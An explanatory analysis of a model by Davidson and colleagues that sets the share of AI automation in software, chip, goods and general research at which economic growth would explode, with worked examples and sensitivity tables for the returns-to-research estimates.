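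General technology is different because it makes the whole economy more productive, including capital. If general research improves technology by fA × rA percent, output immediately rises by the same percentage. The capital multiplier then enlarges this gain. Since the gain was not first multiplied by labour's share, nothing cancels the multiplier, so labour's share appears in the denominator of this term alone.

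If AI does all software research and rS is above one, the software term alone pushes the loop sum above one, even if people do everything else. Fully automating goods production while people do all the research brings the loop sum to exactly one. Aghion and colleagues examine a version of this case with one technology, in which output is technology times capital. Ignoring depreciation, output grows at the growth rate of technology plus the savings rate times the level of technology. As people keep improving technology, the growth rate keeps rising in a Type I explosion, so growth can accelerate even when the loop sum is exactly one, the boundary between steady growth and a singularity.

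### One economy below the line and one above it

This example uses invented numbers, and its results come from the equations above, not from the paper. It assumes that labour's share is 0.6, population grows by 1 percent a year, and the returns to research are 1 for software, 2 for chips and 0.3 for general technology. It also assumes that AI does the same share of tasks in every sector. The loop sum is then 4.5 times the share of tasks AI does, so the threshold is 22.2 percent automation.

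| Tasks that AI does in each sector | Loop sum | Amplification factor | Yearly growth of AI labour | Yearly growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 10 | 36% | 12% |
| 25% | 1.125 | none | no constant rate | no constant rate |

In the 20 percent economy, AI labour grows by 36 percent a year. Effective labour in each sector therefore grows by 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 1, or 8 percent. Software improves by 8 percent a year, chips by 16 percent and general technology by 2.4 percent. Output grows by 2.4/0.6 + 8, or 12 percent. The growth rates of software, chips and output add up to 36 percent, the rate assumed for AI labour, so this path can continue indefinitely.

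In this example, the amplification factor is 10, but output grows only eight times as fast as it would without automation. Automation strengthens the loops, but it also shrinks the part of the work that benefits from a growing population by a fifth.

If the automation share rises to 25 percent, the same 36 percent growth in AI labour makes effective labour grow by 9.75 percent, which supports 43.9 percent growth in AI labour. Repeating the calculation with that rate gives 52.7 percent, then 62.7 percent. The rate rises without limit because each percentage point of growth in AI labour in one round supports 1.125 points in the next, on top of the contribution from population. The rounds are steps in the calculation, not years.

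In this example, raising automation from 0 to 10 percent adds 1 percentage point to output growth, and raising it from 10 to 20 percent adds another 9.5. An economy approaching the threshold could therefore grow very fast before crossing it, although growth would take time to reach the new rates.

### Why the condition gives no date

The loop sum contains only the ratio of λ to β in each field, but the date of a singularity depends on λ and β separately.

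In two hypothetical economies, AI does all software research, the stock of hardware is constant and no other loop operates. Software improves by 10 percent a year at first, and r is 1.1 in both, which is above the threshold for explosive growth. If λ is 0.99 and β is 0.9, software improves by 18 percent a year after 50 years, and the singularity arrives in year 111. If λ is 0.33 and β is 0.3, the rate after 50 years is only 12 percent, and the singularity arrives in year 333. If software improved ten times as fast at the start, both singularities would arrive in a tenth of the time. These figures are also illustrative calculations.

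Near the threshold for explosive growth, an economy that will eventually explode can grow more slowly for a long time than one that never will. The 20 percent economy in the table never reaches a singularity, but its output doubles about every six years.

An explosion in AI labour need not raise output quickly. According to the slides, if technology has any positive weight in production, a singularity in technology also produces one in output. In the combined model, this holds as long as AI does some share of goods production, however small. But if that share is 5 percent and labour's share of income is 60 percent, a millionfold increase in AI labour directly raises output by only about 50 percent, and roughly doubles it once ordinary capital has caught up. An enormous but finite increase in AI labour could therefore leave most of the economy looking familiar, unless AI also improved general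 technology or took over more tasks.

Davidson and colleagues also leave out several sources of delay mentioned in the slides, including the time needed to build things, the cost of expanding capital quickly and learning from experience. In the equations, investment produces working chips immediately, with no delay for building factories.

The slides end with the question of why automating agriculture didn't cause an explosion, when more food could support more people to design better tractors. One of the answers in the slides is that perhaps it did help, since the condition concerns whether an economy is on track for an explosion, however fast it is growing now. The loop sum suggests another answer, which is that mechanising farms left all three research terms at zero because tractors do no research.

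### Adding land

The main model has no land or natural resources. Doubling capital and effective labour doubles output, which may seem to build in the answer, since no economy can double its land. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider a fixed factor in Appendix B of the paper. The slides give the condition in a general form that allows for one with a constant share of income:

fY × (labour's share)/(labour's share + land's share) + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(labour's share + land's share) > 1

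Land weakens the two routes that pass through output. When capital and AI labour expand, output now rises less than proportionally, so it funds fewer new chips. The terms for software and chip research stay the same, because better software and better chips add to AI labour directly.

The effect is small because land's share is small. If land receives 5 percent of income in the invented economy above, with 57 percent going to labour and 38 percent to capital, the threshold rises from 22.2 to 22.7 percent automation. With the rounded estimates in the slides, which give much more weight to chip research, the threshold rises by only about 0.2 percentage points.

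Trammell and Korinek note that the mathematics of a fixed factor such as land also applies to worker skills that other people cannot acquire, and these could earn a much larger share of income. If the fixed share were 30 percent, with labour at 42 percent and capital at 28 percent, the threshold in the example would still be 25 percent. This assumes that only goods production uses the fixed factor. If research also used it, with the same 30 percent weight, the three research terms would shrink by a further 30 percent, and the threshold would rise to about 34 percent.

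Land matters more when goods production is the only automated sector. With a 5 percent land share, fully automating production then gives a loop sum of 0.92 instead of 1, which fits the fast but steady growth that Trammell and Korinek found in such an economy. Automating even a modest share of chip research as well would raise the sum above 1, the threshold for explosive growth.

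## Which numbers set the automation threshold

Calculating the threshold takes four estimates. Davidson and colleagues set labour's share of income at 0.6. For the returns to research, they use 5 in chips and 0.32 in general technology, both from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For software they use about 1, a rounded value based on the estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). The explosion condition then becomes:

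fY + fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA > 1

The 0.53 is 0.32 divided by labour's share. If AI takes over another 1 percent of the tasks in chip research, the loop sum rises by 0.05. The same increase would require AI to take over another 5 percent of the tasks in goods production or software research, or about 9 percent of those in general research.

In their column for general readers, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Under the paper's condition, it does five times as much. Ten is roughly the ratio for chip research compared with general research, so they seem to have named the wrong sector in the column.

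These percentages are all shares of a sector's own tasks, and the sector's size doesn't affect the condition. Far fewer people work in chip research than in producing goods, so 1 percent of chip research tasks is much less work than 1 percent of production tasks. In the model, automation in a small sector can therefore determine whether the whole economy's growth explodes.

### The thresholds

The table shows the paper's thresholds. Each row assumes that AI does the same share of tasks in every sector listed, and that people do all the work in the other sectors.

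| Sectors where AI does part of the work | Condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | fS > 1 | about 100% |
| Software research and goods | fS + fY > 1 | 50% |
| Chip research | 5fH > 1 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | fS + 5fH > 1 | 17% |
| Chip research and goods | 5fH + fY > 1 | 17% |
| Software research, chip research and goods | fS + 5fH + fY > 1 | 14% |
| All four sectors | fS + 5fH + fY + 0.53fA > 1 | 13% |

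The row for chip research alone is the most surprising, since people still do four fifths of that research and all other work in the economy. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, research effort on chips rises by 0.2 percent, because AI does 20 percent of the tasks. With returns of 5, chips eventually become 1 percent better. The same spending then buys 1 percent more computing power, which adds another 1 percent to AI labour. If AI did 21 percent of the tasks, each round would add 1.05 times as much as the one before. In general technology, a 0.2 percent increase in research effort would eventually bring an improvement of only 0.06 percent.

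Chip research also accounts for half of the gap between this model's threshold and that of older models with a single technology. With only general research and goods production, the threshold is 65 percent. Adding software research lowers it to 39 percent, and adding chip research as well lowers it to 13 percent.

Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues report that the long-run growth rate of output would double if AI did 8 percent of the tasks in every sector. The equations in the previous section give about 7 percent when the number of people grows at the same rate in every sector, so the paper probably uses a somewhat different calculation. By the same equations, output would grow 1.4 times as fast as without automation if AI did 4 percent of the tasks, 3.6 times as fast at 10 percent and 9 times as fast at 12 percent.

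### Changing one number at a time

The four estimates are all imprecise, and the table below shows how far the 13 percent threshold moves if one of them is wrong. These results follow from the explosion condition but do not appear in the paper. Each row changes one number and leaves the others at the paper's values. AI does the same share of tasks in every sector except where noted.

| What changes | Paper's value | Test value | Threshold |
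|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 13% |
| Returns to chip research | 5 | 10 | 8% |
| Returns to chip research | 5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Returns to chip research | 5 | 1 | 28% |
| AI does no chip research | | | 39% |
| Returns to software research | 1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Returns to software research | 1 | 1.8 | 12% |
| Returns to general research | 0.32 | 0 | 14% |
| Returns to general research | 0.32 | 1 | 12% |
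| Labour's share of income | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Labour's share of income | 0.6 | 0.7 | 13% |

Only the estimate for chips has a large effect on the threshold. When AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the coefficients. That sum is 7.53, and chip research contributes 5 of it. An estimate for chips that is 10 percent too high makes the threshold about 0.9 percentage points too low, while the same relative error for software makes it only 0.2 points too low.

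Labour's share has little effect on the threshold because it appears only in the term for general research, which is the smallest term. Moving the share from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the threshold from 13.1 to 13.4 percent. The term's small size also makes one weakness of the calibration less serious. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate for general research, 0.32, covers the whole economy, including progress that came from computing, which the model counts separately. Correcting for this would lower the estimate, but even if general research contributed nothing, the threshold would rise by only one percentage point.

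Davidson and colleagues also test the effect of a fixed factor, such as land, that receives 10 percent of income. Adding this factor raises the threshold from 13 to 14 percent, and the automation needed to double long-run growth from 8 to 9 percent.

If the returns to chip research were 1, AI would have to do more than twice as much of the economy's work before growth exploded. With AI doing 10 percent of the tasks in every sector, long-run growth would be 1.4 times as fast as without automation, instead of 3.6 times. If the returns to software research were also as low as 0.5, the threshold would be 33 percent. That is still about half the threshold with a single technology, so the conclusion that partial automation can cause an explosion holds under much more pessimistic estimates, although the threshold would no longer be 13 percent.

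The term for chips could also be small because AI can't do much of the research. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI might become very good at designing and testing chips but still need people to run physical experiments until robots improve. If AI could do only 5 percent of the tasks in chip research, it would have to do about 30 percent of the tasks in each of the other sectors for growth to explode. The condition depends only on the automation share multiplied by the returns, so halving AI's share of chip research raises the threshold for the other sectors as much as halving the returns would.

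Forethought had earlier estimated a chance of about 65 percent that improvements in chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress. In the model, if AI does all the research on chips, this loop fails only if the returns fall from 5 to below 1. A 35 percent chance of failure therefore seems to allow for a very large fall in the returns, or for obstacles that the model omits.

### What the estimate for software decides

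The returns to software research barely affect the 13 percent threshold, but they matter a great deal if AI automates software research long before it automates much else. The paper's six-year simulation models this case, with 5 percent automation in the other three sectors.

Using the paper's estimates, those three sectors contribute 0.33 to the loop sum, including 0.25 from chip research. Software has to contribute the remaining 0.67. If AI does all the research, growth therefore explodes only if the returns to software research exceed 0.67. If the returns are 1, AI needs to do only about two thirds of the research. Without chip research, software would have to contribute 0.92, leaving little room for error in the estimate.

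The next table assumes that AI does all software research. It shows what share of tasks AI would also have to do in the other three sectors for growth to explode, and compares this with the threshold when AI does the same share in all four sectors. These figures are again calculations from the condition, not the paper's results.

| Returns to software research | Software alone | Automation needed in the other sectors | Threshold with equal automation everywhere |
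|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no explosion | 7.7% | 14% |
| 0.83 | no explosion | 2.6% | 14% |
| 1 | exactly on the boundary | any amount above zero | 13% |
| 1.3 | explosion | none | 13% |
| 1.8 | explosion | none | 12% |

The 0.83 estimate comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and the 1.3 estimate from other kinds of software. Davidson and colleagues round this range to 1, which is why their table gives "about 100 percent" for software alone. This rounding obscures a difference between the estimates over whether software alone could cause an explosion. At 0.83, growth from the software loop would fade even if AI did all the research. At 1.3, growth would explode once AI did 77 percent of the research.

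The highest and lowest values in the table are also plausible. The 1.8 is the top of a range that the paper cites for work at leading AI companies. A value near 0.5 could be right because researchers need computing power for their experiments, and automating the researchers does not supply it. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Forethought estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, which is about what one would expect if the best guess for the returns were close to 1.

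At 0.5, growth would not explode even in the paper's simulated scenario, because the loop sum would be 0.83. For growth to explode, AI would have to do nearly 8 percent of the work in the other sectors, instead of 5 percent. Alternatively, AI could do another 4 percent of the tasks in chip research, which would add 0.2 to the loop sum and take it past 1.

An estimate of returns above 1 means that algorithms have improved faster than the effort going into them has grown. In the standard model, returns above 1 are enough for progress to accelerate without limit once AI does all the research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that they might not be enough.

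In the standard model, the parallelization penalty is constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell thinks this is implausible because today's tools limit how much research effort can be useful at once. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let more engineers work in parallel, but someone would have to build it first.

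Growth after automation then depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, progress explodes later than the standard model predicts. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Returns below 1 still rule out an explosion from software alone in Trammell's model, so low estimates of returns are more conclusive than high ones.

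The objection also applies to the 13 percent threshold because, above it, research effort in the model eventually grows without limit in every sector, even though people still do most of the tasks. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling on useful effort by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show when extra agents start mostly duplicating each other's work, and how much better coordination tools can postpone that point.

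## Returns to research in chips and in the wider economy

Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research in chips and in general technology from the same study. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher achieves and how this has changed over the decades. Jones is the economist whose idea production function the model uses. The measure is a simple division:

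research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective researchers

If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 10 percent a year, and it later takes 2,000 to achieve the same 10 percent, research productivity has halved.

The number of effective researchers, as the OECD explains, is total spending on research and development divided by the wage of scientists. This is how many scientists the money could hire if none of it went to equipment. A laboratory that spends 10 million dollars a year and pays each scientist 200,000 counts as 50 effective researchers, even if it employs only 30 and spends the rest of the money on machines and materials.

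### From Moore's law to returns of 5

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a growth rate of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues studied chips from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by dividing the total research spending of Intel, Texas Instruments and a few dozen other chip firms and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

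In the idea production function, if there is no parallelization penalty, research productivity in chips equals H^(−β), so it falls by β percent whenever chips improve by 1 percent. Each year, chips improved by 35 percent and research productivity fell by 6.8 percent, so β is 6.8/35, or 0.19. This rounds to the study's 0.2, which gives r = 1/0.2 = 5.

The total change over the period gives the same answer. Growth of 35 percent a year for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by more than 3 million. Raising 3 million to the power of 0.2 gives about 20, close to the 18-fold rise in research effort.

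The 18-fold rise in research effort is small next to the several-million-fold gain in chip density, even though it sounds like evidence of steeply diminishing returns. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, objects to the word "harder" for this reason. It argues that chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold gain, so it is no surprise that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. (That count is a little high, since doubling every two years gives 21 or 22 doublings by 2014.) The objection concerns whether to treat constant percentage growth as normal and does not dispute the data. Percentage growth matters for the model because AI labour also grows in proportion to chip quality.

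### The estimate for the whole economy

For the US economy, the research outcome is total factor productivity, the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain. Its growth rate fell by somewhat less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s while research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) fell 41-fold.

| | Computer chips | US economy |
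|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Transistors per chip | Total factor productivity |
| Period | 1971 to 2014 | 1930s to 2000s |
| Rise in research effort | 18-fold | 23-fold |
| Fall in research productivity | 18-fold | 41-fold |
| Yearly fall in research productivity | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Yearly growth of the outcome | 35% | about 1.6% |
| Diminishing returns (β) | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Returns to research (r) | 5 | 0.32 |

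Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Returns to research are still far higher in chips, because each year of research produced about twenty times as much progress there.

The calculation of β assumes no parallelization penalty (λ = 1). For chips, this assumption hardly affects r, because when growth is steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, whatever λ is. For the whole economy, where growth slowed, it affects r slightly. If λ were 0.5, the same figures would give an r of about 0.28.

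The study gives β for chips as 0.2, rounded to one decimal place, so the unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25. Those two values correspond to returns of 6.7 and 4, a wide range because r is sensitive to small changes in β when β is close to zero. The unrounded data give 5.1, so the paper's 5 is a fair reading of this source.

### Transistors and computing per dollar

In the model, H is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, but the estimate uses the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues also estimated β using the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry and got 0.4, which gives returns of 2.5. This measure is closer to the model's H because it compares the quality-adjusted output of chip makers with the cost of producing it. With returns of 2.5, the threshold would be about 20 percent instead of 13. However, to measure productivity, statisticians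 have to judge how much better each new chip is than the last. If they underestimate the improvement, measured productivity grows too slowly and the returns look too low.

The blog Nintil makes a related point in defence of the study. The number of transistors has kept rising exponentially, while other measures of chip progress, such as the speed of a single program, have slowed. If research productivity is falling even when measured by transistor counts, it must be falling by the other measures too, including computations per dollar. That argument supports the study's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, but it weakens Davidson and colleagues' use of the study's estimate. Transistor counts give a higher estimate of the returns to research than the other measures would, which makes explosive growth look more likely.

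The gap between growth in computing per dollar and growth in transistor counts depends on the period. Until the mid-2000s, each generation of chips ran at higher speeds, so computing per dollar could grow faster than transistor counts alone would suggest. Speeds then levelled off. AI chips have since gained from using fewer bits for each number, and each halving roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do. Makers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and in some uses 4, which leaves two halvings before reaching a single bit. Transistor counts don't capture this gain, and a forecast that extrapolates it would overstate future progress.

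The study's chip data end in 2014, before most of the growth in AI chips. The rapid expansion since then does not establish the returns to chip research, because it mostly reflects spending on chips. The world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 119 percent a year. Even if chips were still improving by 35 percent a year, that improvement would account for less than a third of the growth. Comparing this year's research budgets with this year's chips would also reveal little about returns, because chips on sale today come from research done years ago.

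### What counts as research effort

The estimate also depends on the 6.8 percent growth in research effort, which varies with whose research is counted. Nintil asks whether to include a chip conglomerate's entire research budget, and how to treat chip makers' suppliers, such as ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of choosing and weighting the firms, and found that effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, which corresponds to returns of about 7.2 and 4.6 respectively. With Intel alone, effort rose about 350-fold and the returns would be 2.6. This is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was a small company in 1971, so much of the increase reflects its growing share of the industry's research.

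The measure of research effort includes research by toolmakers but not money spent on building factories and buying lithography machines. The doubt this raises is an inference from how the accounts work, not a published criticism. How much the omission matters depends on the measure of progress. If factories become more expensive with each generation of chips, the extra cost raises chip prices and so already lowers performance per dollar, but it does not affect transistor counts. Some factory spending also serves as research, since chip makers learn how to produce a new generation partly by running the production line.

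Dividing all research spending by wages also mismeasures equipment, because it treats equipment prices as if they rose in line with scientists' wages. Computers and software tools have become much cheaper relative to those wages, so this method understates growth in the real quantity of equipment. If 40 percent of spending goes on equipment and its price relative to wages falls by 5 percent a year, true research effort grows by 8.8 percent a year instead of 6.8, and the estimated returns drop to 4.

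Chip researchers also benefit from optics, chemistry, materials science and software. The estimate counts all the resulting progress as returns to chip research, which makes ideas in that field look easier to find than they are. If better chips make design tools run faster, and those tools speed up chip research, the help is part of the chip loop and will continue as chips improve, so it belongs in the estimate. But discoveries in optics may not speed up when chip research does. If they make chip research 3 percent faster every year, in addition to the growth in effort, then β is 9.8/35, or 0.28, and the returns are 3.6.

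The patent studies by Liu and Ma and by Ngai and Samaniego don't determine how large this correction should be.

Each correction would change the estimate as follows. The sizes of the corrections are invented, and the results are calculated from the growth rates above, assuming no parallelization penalty.

| Correction | Yearly growth of chip quality | Yearly growth of effort, with outside help | Returns to chip research |
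|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Computing per dollar grew more slowly than transistor counts | 25% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| Research equipment became cheaper | 35% | 8.8% | 4.0 |
| Other fields helped | 35% | 9.8% | 3.6 |
| All three | 25% | 11.8% | 2.1 |

Even with all three corrections, returns are well above 1, and the threshold is a little over 21 percent. Effort grew by 11.8 percent a year, so returns would be 1 only if chip quality had grown at the same rate, a third of the pace of Moore's law.

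A more general problem is that the data vary so little. Erdil and colleagues warn that estimates of idea production can be highly uncertain because the data are poor, the model may be wrong, or inputs and outputs are strongly correlated. Moore's law clearly illustrates the problem of correlation. Transistor counts and research spending both rose fairly steadily for four decades, so the data amount to two slopes, and the estimate is the ratio between them. Any other quantity that grew by about 7 percent a year would have fitted just as well as research effort. The direction of cause is also unclear, since better chips bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. The data cannot show what would have happened if effort had suddenly grown ten times as fast, which is the situation the model describes.

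### Physical limits

If r is constant, each doubling of chip quality requires the same percentage increase in research effort. To keep chip quality improving at the same pace, effort must rise by 15 percent per doubling when r is 5, by 41 percent when r is 2, and by 100 percent when r is 1.

Forethought expects the returns to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, and eventually to drop below 1 as chips approach some physical limit. The period of accelerating growth would then be the lower half of an S-shaped curve. Forethought lowers its estimate further in deference to experts who argue that current chipmaking methods are close to fundamental limits, but it still thinks the returns are comfortably above 1.

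A 43-year average of r cannot show how close the limit is, because r would be high for as long as the limit was far away. Recent years would be a better guide, but an estimate from fewer years would be noisier. Moore's own trend had no obvious break before 2014, but chip makers kept it going by moving to new materials and transistor shapes. Assuming constant returns in effect means assuming that such replacements will keep turning up, with a predictable amount of research, until AI sets off the explosion.

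### Experiments and equipment

Even if a figure of 5 accurately describes the returns to past chip research, it may overstate what AI labour can achieve, because chip research also needs clean rooms, test wafers and instruments. Forethought adjusts for this in its own estimate, which starts from returns of about 5 on all the inputs to chip research, based on an earlier report by Davidson. If human thinking accounts for 60 percent of those inputs, doubling it alone has returns of about 3. Forethought then roughly doubles the figure, to about 6, because better chips allow companies to train more capable models as well as run more copies. Before adjusting for physical limits, it lowers the figure to about 4 because it expects returns to decline over time.

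The doubling has no counterpart in the 2026 model, where chips that are twice as good do twice as much AI work. Without it, the other steps lower the returns from 5 to 3 and then to about 2. So an estimate by a group that includes one of the paper's authors supports a lower number than the paper uses.

Taking equipment into account does not always make an explosion less likely, however. Equipment is something the economy can buy, so higher output pays for more of it. Suppose that labour has a weight of 60 percent in chip research, equipment has 40 percent, and spending on equipment keeps pace with output. One percent more output then adds 0.4 percent to research effort and eventually 2 percent to chip quality, at returns of 5. This gives the condition:

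fS + 3fH + 3 × (fY + 0.53fA) > 1

Compared with the paper's condition, the weight on chip research falls from 5 to 3, but the weights on goods production and general research triple. If AI works only in chip research, it has to do 33 percent of the tasks there instead of 20. If it does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold falls from 13 percent to just under 12. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that output can be turned into useful research equipment quickly. A new factory or lithography machine takes years to build, which would slow the loop without changing the condition.

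People may also have to run the experiments, which would lower fH and leave r unchanged. Forethought describes chip technology as "virtual", meaning that better AI leads straightforwardly to better designs and only the production of chips needs robots. Davidson and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 paper. AI can design a circuit on a computer and easily simulate the result. Developing a new manufacturing process means making wafers, measuring what went wrong and trying again, and much of the gain in transistor density came from this work. If AI takes over mainly design, it will automate the part of the research that contributed less to the trend used to estimate r.

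### Returns for AI researchers

The study measured the returns to human research, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the returns to AI research may be different. They cite Ekerdt and Wu (2025) on the quality of researchers. The people best suited to research tend to become researchers first, so when a field expands, its newer members are on average less able. Some of the apparent fall in research productivity therefore comes from this decline in average ability, and ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the data suggest.

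Suppose the average quality of researchers halved over each period. Research effort in chips would then have risen 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and the returns would be about 7. Returns for the whole economy would be 0.40 instead of 0.32. The true correction may be smaller because the number of effective researchers is calculated by dividing research spending by an average wage, so less able researchers already count as less than one each if they earn less.

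The correction would apply especially to AI, because a company that doubles its AI labour by running more copies of a system gets copies exactly as good as the first ones. However, human researchers also choose which problems to work on and notice when a result looks wrong, and the historical data include the value of that judgement. If AI has weaker judgement, doubling AI labour would achieve less than doubling the number of people did.

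### Computing inside the estimate for general research

The 0.32 for general research includes gains from computing, and removing them requires two corrections that work in opposite directions. Suppose that a quarter of the growth in productivity since the 1930s came from computing. Removing it would raise β from 3.1 to about 4.1 and lower the returns to 0.24. But one should then also remove the researchers who work on computing, whose numbers have grown especially fast. The remaining research effort would grow more slowly, which would push the returns back up, so the net error in the 0.32 is probably small.

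International spillovers could matter more. American firms use ideas from around the world, but the estimate counts only American research. If research abroad grew faster than research at home, the effort behind US growth rose by more than 23-fold, and the true returns are lower than 0.32. This is also an inference from how the study defines effort.

### How likely the chip loop is to accelerate

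Forethought used its own estimate of the returns to put the chance that the chip technology loop leads to accelerating progress at 65 percent. The chance rises to about 75 percent if AI also automates software research, and to about 90 percent if robots build the chips as well. These figures don't account for regulation and other human obstacles, and come from what Forethought calls a rough research note.

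The odds rise slowly as loops are added because the loops share some weaknesses. If software and chips had independent chances of success of 50 and 65 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 82.5 percent, before counting cases where they succeed only together. Forethought gives a lower figure because the same discovery could weaken both. For example, extra intelligence might not help research much if people are already close to the point where other things limit progress. More computing power might also fail to produce more intelligence, which would weaken the loops through chip technology and chip production.

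The 65 percent probability requires only that returns to chip research exceed 1, while a threshold of 13 percent requires returns close to 5. Someone could therefore accept the probability and still reject the threshold.

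## Returns to research in AI software

Estimates of the returns to research in AI software fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for an explosion from software alone. Returns to chip research stay well above 1 even after several corrections.

The table below shows how much this matters if the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The figures come from the idea production function with no parallelization penalty and fixed hardware. They exclude the time that experiments and training take.

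| Returns to software research | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years | never |
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 months | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | never |
| 1.3 | 15% shorter | 5.4 months | after 6.8 months |
| 1.8 | 27% shorter | 3.6 months | after 3.8 months |

Returns below 1 don't rule out fast progress at first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use the example in the top row, where returns are 0.7 and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems, which also reflects better hardware and higher spending.

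### Chess engines and other established software

The best data come from Stockfish, the chess program behind the 0.83 estimate. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by converting gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into savings in computing, with about 99 Elo points counting as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out changes to the program.

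They then fitted the idea production function to 255 observations. Their version includes random noise with sudden jumps, like the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives returns of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is 1.2 standard errors below 1, which is too close to conclude that the returns are below 1.

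Simply dividing the growth rates gives a very different answer of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. That ratio equals r only when both quantities grow at steady rates, and the fitted exponents imply that Stockfish's progress was slowing. By a calculation not in the study, extra testing raised its growth rate by about 9 percent a year (0.39 × 23), while diminishing returns lowered it by about 26 percent (0.48 × 55). The growth rate was therefore falling towards the 19 percent a year that the growth in testing could sustain. Dividing the growth rates treats the temporary growth above that level as permanent.

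Stockfish is an imperfect guide to AI research. The study measures effort by counting experiments, whereas effort in the 2026 model is labour. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so progress could drive effort as well as the reverse. The study does not correct for this. But the tests have a statistically detectable effect on progress. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the US data behind the 0.32 figure for general technology, they could not rule out that research effort had no effect.

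For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement and measured effort by the number of authors publishing in each field.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Returns (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
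| SAT solvers | 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

With so little data, the results depend partly on the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues began with a range for r of 0.03 to 37, and a single observation in each field narrowed it to the ranges in the table. Those ranges also depend on the model being correct and on author counts being a good measure of effort.

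Only the range for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, is entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues based it on a rough inference from an earlier study, which had found that better algorithms helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware did. They assumed that the algorithms, like hardware under Moore's law, had doubled in efficiency every two years. The figure of 1.3 that Davidson and colleagues cite for software other than chess is between the medians for linear programming and computer vision.

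Forethought starts from the same estimates, treats the one for computer vision as the most relevant, and adjusts for what the estimates miss. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning a model after its main training run and giving it tools, multiplies the gains from better training algorithms. Forethought thinks counting post-training might double the estimated returns, and counting new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might double them again. Its best guess for the returns is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if researchers have a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

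Both upward adjustments are judgements, and they add to the measured progress without adding the work that produced it. An estimate that includes the gains from post-training should also include the people working on it, and if their number has grown faster than the rest of the field, the estimate would fall. The estimate is also not an independent check on the 2026 paper, because Davidson is an author of both.

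### How fast AI software improves

Frontier AI has no public record of progress and effort as detailed as Stockfish's. Researchers usually estimate the growth rates of progress and effort separately and divide one by the other, even though this method gave a misleading answer for chess.

Davidson and colleagues use a rate of software progress of 110 percent a year, continuously compounded, which is a threefold annual gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a similar estimate for the main training runs of models from 2012 to 2023. Forethought reports its 95 percent range as one doubling every 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold gain a year.

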